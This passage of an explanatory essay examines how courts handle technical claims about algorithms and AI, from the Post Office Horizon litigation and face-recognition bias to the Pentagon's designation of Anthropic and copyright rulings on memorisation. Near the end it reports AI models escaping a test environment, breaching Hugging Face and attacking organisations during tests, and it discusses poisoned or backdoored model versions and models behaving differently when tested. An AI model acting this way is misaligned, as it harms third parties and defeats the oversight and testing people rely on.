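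According to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not data that a device only records. Horizon would have been hard to classify, because it both recorded each sale at the counter and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. The presumption was still in force later that year, when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform.

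### Two experts on Horizon

In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 current and former subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, argued that the Horizon IT system had shown shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office blamed the shortfalls on carelessness or crime and had made the subpostmasters pay for them. The two sides agreed on 15 questions about the system for the judge to answer (Fraser, 2019, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*). Each side called an IT expert, Jason Coyne for the subpostmasters and Robert Worden for the Post Office.

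Coyne worked from the error records kept by Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon. These were a log of known errors and separate files, called PEAKs, on how its staff had investigated and fixed each fault. Coyne read about ten times as many of these records as Worden did. He concluded that Horizon had contained many thousands of errors and that its reliability was questionable.

Worden called his approach "top down". He began with the safeguards that Horizon's designers had built in, then used statistics to estimate how much the system's errors could have cost the claimants. His estimate was roughly £72,000, or 0.4% of their total shortfall of about £18 million.

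Justice Fraser preferred Coyne's evidence. The agreed question was whether errors could have caused shortfalls, and nobody had asked the experts to ignore errors below a certain cost. The claimants alleged that many small faults had left individual branches owing thousands of pounds each, not that a single fault had cost millions.

An average can also hide such losses. If a fault costs 60 of 12,000 branches £1,000 each, the average loss is only £5 a branch. A random group of 555 branches would include about three of the affected ones. But people who have lost money are much more likely to sue, so a group of claimants could include most of the 60.

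Worden's searches missed some evidence as well. He found 259 entries in the error log by searching for the pound sign, but Fujitsu's staff did not always use it. In the PEAKs they sometimes wrote "pds", or just the number.

A month into the trial, Worden realized that he could search the records for the claimants' branch codes. He had held the records for months. He wrote a third report and, on the advice of the Post Office's lawyers, emailed it directly to the court. The Post Office did not ask to rely on it, and the judge criticized the episode at length.

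The experts also agreed on more than their clients' positions suggested. By the trial they accepted that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts, and that some causes of a shortfall were difficult or impossible for a subpostmaster to identify. Fraser found that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust.

That result depended on access to the error log, which the Post Office and Fujitsu had resisted. In the copy of the judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), Fraser recounts that Fujitsu had told the Post Office the log contained nothing relevant. The Post Office's lawyer suggested, as a compromise, that Coyne inspect it at Fujitsu's premises. Coyne found it highly relevant, and Worden later called it "a rich source of evidence". Fraser wrote that if the court had accepted Fujitsu's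 description, neither he nor the experts would have learned the extent of the errors.

Coyne's inspection also revealed that the PEAKs existed. The Post Office released more than 218,000 of them two weeks before the experts' reports were due. After the trial had ended, it released another 5,000 or so versions of error log entries, which it had earlier said no longer existed. Fraser said he would probably not have reopened the trial to hear evidence on them.

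A jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmistress, of theft in 2010. She too had an expert, the computer scientist Charles McLachlan. He never received the full error records, so he could suggest how Horizon might have failed but could not show that it had. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

### Tools that nobody had validated for Indigenous prisoners

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the experts could see how five prison assessment tools produced their scores, but not whether the scores were accurate for Jeffrey Ewert, the Métis man who challenged them. Canada's prison service used the tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Ewert was serving life sentences, and the results could affect his security level and his chances of parole.

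Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that tools developed mainly on non-Indigenous people might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners. The government called Marnie Rice, who had helped develop two of the five tools. The trial judge accepted Hart's evidence, but a federal appeal court reversed the ruling because Ewert had not shown that the tools produced wrong results.

The Supreme Court of Canada restored the ruling in part, by seven votes to two. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure the information it uses about offenders is accurate. The service had known about the concern for years but had not done the research to settle it. The court held that this breached the statute, and that the service had to do the research if it wanted to keep using the tools.

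Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk that Indigenous prisoners posed. Hart's evidence, which was the same for both parts of the case, showed that the prison service had neglected a duty to check the tools but did not prove that their scores were wrong.

The research did not have to be large. If 30% of the men in a score band reoffended in the original studies but only 20% of Indigenous men in that band did, a study following about 150 of them would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The prison service, not Ewert, held the records for such a study.

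### Face recognition that the police had not checked

*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) had a similar outcome. Police in Cardiff used cameras and software called NeoFace Watch to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued among other things that the force had neglected its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether their policies might discriminate.

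His expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, explained that face recognition can make more mistakes with some groups if the training images include too few of them. He could not say whether this software had that problem, because he had not seen its training data. An employee of the supplier replied that the company had trained the software on equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but the company kept the details secret for commercial reasons.

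The police relied on their own count of alerts. Of 290 alerts, 188 were for men and 102 for women. About 66% of the alerts for men were wrong, compared with 82% of those for women. A police officer attributed some of the difference to a few women on the list whose faces resembled many others. Nearly all the wrong alerts were for white people, which the police took as reassurance about racial bias.

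The count could not support that conclusion, because it left out everyone who had walked past without triggering an alert. If the cameras scanned 10,000 white people and 500 Black people, and gave 100 false alerts for the first group and 15 for the second, white people would account for 87% of the false alerts. But the false positive rate would be 1% for white people and 3% for Black people.

The Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their duty because they had never satisfied themselves, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The court did not find that the software was biased. The judges understood why a supplier might want secrecy, but said this did not excuse a public body from its own duty.

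The police later commissioned a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory reported in 2023 that a newer version of the software showed no statistically significant differences by race or sex at stricter settings, but wrongly matched Black people more often at looser ones. It ran the software on volunteers' faces and did not need the training data. Jain could have designed such a test if the supplier had let him use the software.

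### What access allowed the experts to do

| Case | Expert | Subject | Access | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | David Thompson, for the defendant | Limits of COMPAS at sentencing | Training in the tool, but no formula or Wisconsin results | Partly: two of the required cautions match his testimony, but the sentence stood |
| SyRI | None on the model; Philip Alston, a UN expert, filed a brief on human rights | Effects on poor neighborhoods | None to the model | The State lost because nobody could verify its claims |
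| Uber and Ola | None on the software | None | None | The courts decided on the parties' own accounts |
| Robodebt | Jerome Fahrer, an economist, for the applicants | Interest on repaid debts | Not needed for his subject | The case settled before he testified |
| *Bates* | Jason Coyne and Robert Worden | Whether errors caused shortfalls | Fujitsu's error records, some of them late | Yes: the records showed the errors |
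| *Ewert* | Stephen Hart and Marnie Rice | Accuracy for Indigenous prisoners | The tools and published research, but no adequate validation | Yes, under the statute; no, under the constitution |
| *Bridges* | Anil Jain, and an employee of the supplier | Bias in face recognition | Jain had no training data; the supplier would not disclose it | Yes: the police had not checked for a known risk |

Thompson, Hart and Jain all testified that a tool might be wrong for a certain kind of person, but none of them could say how often. An expert without access to the software or a set of past results can describe a method's limits from general knowledge but can't test its outputs. Coyne had past results and was the only one of the four who could point to particular errors.

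Hart and Jain still helped to win their cases, because the law required a public body to check its tools. Thompson, testifying for Loomis, could not rely on such a rule. Loomis had to show that the judge had used the score improperly, and general doubts about COMPAS could not prove that.

Judges can do much without experts by using the burden of proof. In The Hague and in the Amsterdam appeal, they asked the operator to support its claims and ruled against it when it could not. This protects people from unsupported claims but does not show whether the system works. It also works poorly when an operator gives a confident but misleading description, as Fujitsu did.

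Judges can also do simple arithmetic, which was all that anyone needed to see the error in Robodebt.

### How well judges understand error rates

The best-known studies of American judges are more than 20 years old. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges about *Daubert*. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening expert evidence, but only about 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates.

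Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges descriptions of an expert's study. Some versions had a serious flaw, such as the lack of a proper control group, and others were sound. The flaws did not reliably affect whether the judges would admit the evidence. This is worse than a poor score on definitions, because judges have to make admissibility decisions in real cases.

In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges to estimate the chance that negligence caused an accident in which a barrel broke loose and injured someone. In the problem, workers fasten one barrel in 1,000 negligently. A negligently fastened barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, and a properly fastened one 1% of the time.

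When a barrel breaks loose, the chance that workers fastened it negligently is about 8%. Among 100,000 barrels, workers fasten 100 negligently, and 90 of those break loose. Of the other 99,900, 999 break loose, so negligence explains 90 of 1,089 accidents. Of the 159 judges who answered this question, 41% chose the correct range, below 25%, and 40% chose a figure above 75%. A judge who makes the second group's mistake would also assume that a fraud flag is probably right because the software catches 90% of fraudsters.

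Dutch research suggests that the problem also exists outside the United States. De Keijser and Elffers (2012) found that judges and defense lawyers often misread the probabilities in forensic reports and overestimated their own understanding of them. Judges who don't realize they have misunderstood a report have no reason to ask for help.

These studies are limited because the judges answered short written questions without lawyers to point out mistakes, and judges who trained more recently may do better. At trial, judges also have time to learn, as Fraser did over several months with two experts and hundreds of pages of explanation, but judges in ordinary cases rarely get that much help. The safest way to prevent misreading is to express error rates as counts, because "90 of 1,089 accidents" is much harder to misread than "90% of badly fastened barrels".

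### Should judges appoint their own experts?

American federal judges can appoint experts but rarely do. In a Federal Judicial Center study published in 1993, only about one in five had ever done so. Many saw no need if the parties' experts did their job, and some were reluctant to interfere in a contest between the two sides.

A contest between opposing experts may not work when the sides are unequal. Many people who challenge a welfare debt or a lost account cannot afford an expert. A court-appointed expert would give them some of the technical help that the 555 subpostmasters obtained by pooling their claims.

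Appointing an expert can also help when a company will not show its software to an opponent, because the company may have fewer grounds for refusing a neutral expert bound by confidentiality. The Vienna court appointed one to find out what a credit agency needed to disclose. Dutch law would have allowed the Hague judges to appoint one to examine SyRI. The State might still have refused access, but a refusal would have been harder to justify.

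Neutral experts can also settle a scientific question that arises in thousands of cases. In 1996 a federal judge handling lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the studies. They reported in 1998 that the research did not show that implants caused diseases of the immune system or connective tissue.

The main objection to appointing a single neutral expert is that a judge who cannot choose between two experts is no better placed to evaluate one. The judge is likely to defer to that expert and may never hear about a mistake. If the court in *Bates* had appointed one expert who shared Worden's method, it might well have heard that errors explained 0.4% of the shortfalls, with nobody to point out what that figure left out. In the actual case, the contest between the experts exposed the faults in his approach.

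A neutral expert is therefore most useful for establishing facts that do not depend on the choice of method. The expert could run the software on cases both sides have agreed on, confirm that a disclosed formula matches the one in use, or draw a random sample of past decisions. The parties' own experts could then argue about what the results mean. Using all of these experts would cost more than using one, so it makes most sense when a system has affected many people. For a single disputed decision, a judge could first order the operator to produce its validation results and error counts, and appoint an expert only if the operator has none or the parties dispute them.

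## How are courts handling technical claims about today's AI models?

In August and September 2026, two American courts ruled on the same claim about Anthropic's Claude models and reached opposite results. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, said that Anthropic might interfere with military systems running on the models. Both courts worked from written records, and most of the technical detail came from Anthropic's executives.

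### The Pentagon's claim about Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited them from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which would have removed both limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and in early March he formally did so under two statutes. Anthropic brought two cases because only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review a designation under one of those statutes.

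Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, made the technical case in a four-page memo. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He added that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

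Two Anthropic executives answered in sworn declarations that once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. They said the model does not change on its own, and that a new version is a separately trained model, which the military and its cloud providers test before installing it.

The government offered no evidence against this and changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or cut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that access to installed models was not the department's "true concern". The government still worried about "model poisoning", a hidden fault that Anthropic might train into a future version. According to Lawfare,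 it also feared undisclosed guardrails that reflected the company's private view of morality.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The statute at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

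The government argued that predicting supply-chain risk was its field of expertise and that Judge Lin should defer to it. Lin replied that even maximum deference could not help the government, because nobody had given a concrete reason to expect sabotage. She also found that officials had not acted as if they believed the danger was real. The day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed working with the company on a newer model, Mythos.

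Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She set the designation aside but left the department free to choose another supplier.

### The appeals ruling in Washington

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use.

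In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. He reasoned that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users, and that there had recently been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas.

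The majority answered the evidence about installed models by pointing to future ones. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition does not depend on motive.

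Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" covers only subversive and deceptive acts because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage," so the statute does not apply to a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
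|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the act must be hostile | No |
| Weight of the evidence on installed models | Showed that the main fear was unfounded | Did not settle the matter, because new versions will follow |
| Free speech | The government retaliated | The government acted because of a refused contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

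The majority was right that Anthropic can influence future versions of Claude, since training a model means shaping its behavior. But so can every company that sells an AI model, so this cannot be what made Anthropic a special risk. The case for a special risk therefore rested on the other two reasons, and the California record weakens both. The refusals it documents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the overseas dispute, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the military's use of Claude, but chief executive Dario Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

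The department still had reason to worry, because a supplier that refuses two uses today may refuse a third next year. The panel was divided on whether that worry amounts to a risk of manipulation under the statute.

### How far the judges deferred

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao questioned at the May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Their opinion treated weighing the risks of a new technology as the Secretary's job, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The opinion also accepted his decision to make "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude separately.

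The Hague court had been far stricter with the Dutch State over SyRI, partly because that case concerned citizens' private lives, whereas the Pentagon was choosing what to buy for its own networks.

Neither American ruling rests on evidence of how well the military's tests would catch a hidden fault. If testers give a new model 1,000 realistic tasks, they will almost certainly see a fault that affects one task in 100, but they have about a 90% chance of missing one that affects one in 10,000. A fault that appears only after a particular phrase could escape ordinary testing. Michael's fear about future versions was therefore technically plausible, but it applied to every supplier. The department had tested Claude and audited Anthropic's software for intrusions, and it did not say that either the tests or the audit had found anything. A judge could have asked to see those results in private.

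### What happened next

The two rulings do not formally conflict, because the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. In practice, the Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the department's systems.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November.

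### Does a trained model contain copies?

Copyright cases also raise the question of whether a trained model contains copies of the works its developer used. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training, and nobody can read a song by looking at them. But some models can reproduce a training text almost word for word, which researchers call memorization.

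In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT returned the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The judges compared the outputs with the lyrics and decided that texts of such length and complexity could not match by chance. In their view, lyrics stored only as probabilities are still a copy if a user can retrieve them.

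OpenAI also relied on an exception that lets developers copy works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis. The court held that the exception covers copies made to prepare the analysis, but not a model that retains whole lyrics.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had unlawfully brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be something intangible, such as a file. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

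The judges considered similar technology but different evidence. GEMA had model outputs that matched nine songs. Getty did not argue that the model's weights stored its photographs, and argued that its claim could succeed even if they did not.

Both findings can be correct, because a model may memorize a few works and not the rest. Stable Diffusion's weights take up a few gigabytes, and its developers trained it on roughly two billion images. That leaves about two bytes per image, enough for one or two letters of text, so the model cannot hold most of its training set. But in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 350,000 of the pictures that appeared most often in the training data and recovered about 100 that the model had memorized. A claimant who could recover its own photographs this way would give an English court a harder question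 than Getty did.

The Munich ruling was open to appeal when issued, and in December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing copy point.

### Who rejected the job applicant?

Judge Lin is also hearing *Mobley v. Workday*, a leading American case on automated hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer turned him down. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

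Workday's main technical claim was that employers make the decisions and its software only applies their criteria. In July 2024 Judge Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software itself recommended some applicants and rejected others. She cited a rejection he received at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. A timestamp is modest evidence, but an applicant can obtain it without access to the software. The drivers in the Amsterdam cases could have used the same kind of record to question whether anyone at Uber had reviewed their accounts.

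In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over, going back to September 2020. Workday had objected that the group would be unmanageable, since employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 she extended the group to people scored or ranked by HiredScore, a screening product Workday had bought, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched those features on.

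These orders decided who could join the case, not whether the software disadvantages older applicants. The parties could test that without the software's code. For example, if it recommends 30% of applicants under 40 and 20% of older applicants with similar qualifications, the gap needs an explanation. Measuring "similar qualifications" would be difficult, because experience often increases with age.

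### Who ended the patient's care?

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action in Minnesota, concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving the hospital. The plaintiffs are patients and the families of patients who have died. They say UnitedHealth used the estimates to override doctors and stop paying for care too early. According to the complaint, managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. UnitedHealth says the program helps staff plan care and does not decide coverage.

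In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the claims for breach of contract, since UnitedHealth had told customers in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. Those claims raise the same question as the Uber cases, which is whether a person really made the decision. If the complaint is right about the 1% target, the evidence should be in UnitedHealth's records, because staff who exercised independent judgment would sometimes have approved much longer stays than the program predicted.

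The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, is weaker than it looks. The complaint bases it on patients winning about nine in ten appeals against denials, but also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. As with Robodebt's debts, a random sample would give a better estimate, in this case with independent doctors reviewing the sampled denials.

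### An expert's invented sources

Generative AI has also introduced errors into the evidence that courts rely on to understand it. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a political commentator and a state legislator challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) to influence elections. To defend the law, the state's attorney general submitted a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third.

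Hancock admitted that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and had not noticed the errors. He said he had left himself notes to add citations, and that the model had apparently filled them in. He stood by the substance of his opinion and asked to file a corrected version.

Judge Laura Provinzino refused in January 2025 and excluded the declaration. She accepted that the mistake was unintentional, but wrote that citing fake sources under penalty of perjury had destroyed Hancock's credibility with the court. She did not object to experts using AI for research, but suggested that lawyers ask their witnesses whether they had used it and what they had done to check the results.

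The plaintiffs' lawyers found the problem by looking up the references, which took no technical knowledge. An invented statistic or a misdescribed experiment would have been harder to catch, especially in a case where only one side could afford an expert.

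## Could courts oversee far more capable AI in the same way?

Courts could use only some of the methods from the four cases on far more capable AI. They could still decide whether the law allows a system and make its operator justify it, because neither requires anyone to understand the model. Written warnings, human review and expert inspection depend on people recognizing the model's mistakes, which becomes harder as models improve. Courts may also be too slow, since the four cases took years.

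### How long the cases took

| System | First use | First ruling | Latest ruling | First use to latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 2012, across Wisconsin | January 2015: trial judge refuses a new sentencing hearing | June 2017: US Supreme Court declines the case | About 5 years |
| SyRI | 2015, first projects | February 2020 | February 2020 | About 5 years |
| Uber | By 2018, the earliest year in the Dutch regulator's findings | February 2021 | October 2023: penalties for withholding information | About 5 years |
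| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019: *Amato* | June 2026: second settlement | 11 years |

AI companies replace their models much faster than courts decide appeals. The drivers' appeal against Uber took slightly more than two years. In the two years after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. If an appeal about GPT-4 had begun at its release and taken as long as the drivers' appeal, OpenAI could have responded to the judgment by saying it no longer used that model.

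Courts are sometimes faster. Anthropic got rulings on both of its Pentagon designations within seven months. But it could afford two lawsuits at once, and it knew from the first day that the government had acted against it, whereas people flagged by SyRI often did not know they had been flagged.

### Warnings need a reader with other evidence

In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores if they read written cautions and gave independent reasons for the sentence. This works only if the judge has other evidence. Judge Horne, who sentenced Loomis, had Loomis's criminal record. An official who relies on a model's summary of 40,000 pages of bank records has no independent reasons for a decision unless somebody reads the records. A capable model could also draft the reasons that the official presents as independent, and an appeal court would struggle to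 tell.

The Wisconsin cautions listed known limits of a tool with a narrow purpose. A developer that cannot fully explain its general-purpose model can warn that the model makes mistakes, but cannot list them all. A list written for one version may also be wrong for the next.

Scale is also a problem. Employers used Workday's software to reject 1.1 billion job applications in less than five years. If a person had spent five minutes writing independent reasons for each rejection, the work would have taken about 92 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 55,000 people.

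A warning reaches the reader before the decision, which matters if the harm cannot be undone. But in the experiment with Wisconsin's cautions, participants who read them did not change their decisions.

### The burden of proof without an explanation

The operators that lost in The Hague and in the Amsterdam appeal had information they could have disclosed, but the developer of a large model might disclose everything it has and still be unable to explain why the model refused a particular applicant.

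Judges can still reach a decision under the rule in that case, because they do not have to infer that the operator is hiding something. They only have to decide who should lose if nobody can show that the system is acceptable, and the operator chose to use it. The number of decisions makes no difference, and if the operator changes the model, it has to justify the new version too.

If courts demanded a full explanation of a model, every large model would fail, including the accurate ones. Courts would do better to ask for evidence that a careful operator could produce without understanding how the model works, such as its error rate in a random sample of its decisions.

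The burden of proof matters only once somebody has sued. To prevent irreversible harm, the operator would have to meet the burden before using the system, as drug companies must before selling a new medicine. Courts can rarely require this unless a law does.

### Human review when the model is usually right

In 2023 the Amsterdam appeal judges asked what Uber's reviewers had actually done. Their question assumed that a careful reviewer improves the decisions, which may not be true if the model is more accurate than the reviewer.

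Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer working alone is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The reviewer will disagree with the model in 18 of the 20 wrong cases, but also in 98 of the 980 right ones. If the reviewer's decision always stands, the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 100, even though the reviewer has and uses real authority to change the outcome, as the law requires.

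Reviewers can still help by finding information missing from the model's input. For example, a driver might explain in an interview that someone else had used his account. Courts could therefore ask what new information the reviewer obtained, and give less weight to how often the reviewer overruled the software.

When a system makes millions of decisions, its operator can review a random sample. Checking 1,000 out of a million would measure a 2% error rate to within about one percentage point. The operator could then estimate that around 20,000 people had received a wrong decision, but would have identified only the 20 or so in the sample. The others would still need a way to complain.

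Review after the event is of little use against AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations during tests. A reviewer could have prevented these attacks only if the models had needed the reviewer's approval before making outside connections.

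### Ruling on the law alone

Judges in The Hague struck down the SyRI provisions without seeing the model, and Robodebt's debts were invalid regardless of the software's quality. Ruling on a system's legal basis in this way would carry over best to more capable AI, because it requires no explanation of the model and a single ruling can cover later versions and every person affected. In the Netherlands, an interest group can also challenge a law before the system has harmed anyone.

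But this kind of oversight works only if the system breaks an existing legal rule. Robodebt fell because social security law required officials to use fortnightly income. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) studied 559 US federal court opinions from 2006 to 2026 in disputes where AI played a part. It found that judges mostly apply older doctrines, so outcomes depend more on which harms existing statutes recognize than on where AI has done damage. It found no cases about certifying that an AI system is safe.

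Their search covered only federal opinions that used the term "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages, so it would have missed *State v. Loomis*, a state case about a "risk assessment". Their figures are therefore a rough guide to how often people sue over algorithms. Their finding that courts see only part of the harm is better supported, because they compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents and found large gaps.

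### What an expert could inspect

The defense expert in *Pickett* wanted TrueAllele's source code because the code determined the result. A large language model's behavior depends mainly on its weights. Reading 100 billion weights at one per second would take about 3,200 years, and the reader would learn almost nothing, because a single weight has no meaning on its own.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal mechanisms behind a model's behavior to try to work out what its weights do together. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

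Some of this research could help a court now or soon. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that interpretability research could make the reasons for a model's outputs easier to obtain, and help detect works that a model has memorized and can reproduce word for word. Detecting memorized works bears directly on the copyright dispute over whether a trained model contains copies.

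Proving that something is absent is much harder. If a developer told a court that its model contained no hidden harmful mechanism, an expert could not confirm it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls this kind of verification "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights, so a court order for full access would not be enough to verify the claim.

Two experts could also give different explanations that both fit the model's behavior. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found in small networks that several different internal circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. In a loan case, one expert might point to a circuit that responds to missed payments, and another to one that responds to the applicant's postcode. If both circuits reproduce the refusals, the judge has no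 basis for choosing between them. Changing only the postcode and rerunning the model would be more informative, and requires no theory of the model's inner workings.

A model may behave differently during testing, so test evidence is strongest when records of the same version in ordinary use show the same behavior.

Agents are even harder to explain. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a full mechanistic understanding of how agents behave over long tasks is far beyond current methods, but narrower targets are realistic, such as finding the circuits that make a model follow harmful instructions.

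### The hopeful and the sceptical case

One reason for hope is that judges have already ruled on systems they did not understand, by making the operator prove its claims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes recent EU reforms as a similar move, because they shift part of the burden of proof to the companies that develop and use AI. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

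The comparison fits in one respect, because a court can hold a manufacturer liable without knowing exactly why the charger exploded. It fits less well when the harm is hard to see, as when a rejected job applicant has no way of knowing whether the software made a mistake.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that lawsuits would leave the first real standards for advanced AI to "judges and juries with no particular expertise". It argues that companies could not know those standards in advance, and that the standards would reflect the facts of whichever cases happened to arise. Yu and Hutson's findings also show that courts depend on claimants whose harm fits an existing law.

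AI may lead more people to sue, since those without lawyers can use it to draft their complaints. But *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of cases brought without lawyers in US federal courts, found that judges dismiss complaints with signs of AI drafting more often than other complaints. It warns that filings may grow faster than the courts' capacity to handle them.

Sceptics also doubt that courts and regulators get enough information. In a November 2026 open letter, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the EU's most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Judges may also defer to the state, as the majority of judges in Washington did when they upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

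Lack of expertise is the weakest of these objections, because the Hague judges needed no technical knowledge to see that the State had not justified SyRI. Lack of evidence is more serious. In Australia, the claimants' lawyers settled without many of the documents that a public inquiry later obtained. Delay is also serious, because a judgment cannot give back time already spent in prison. Loomis had been in prison for almost three years when the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled.

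### The EU's power to examine models

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It starts by asking the developer for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the foundation of enforcement, and notes that a developer can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers.

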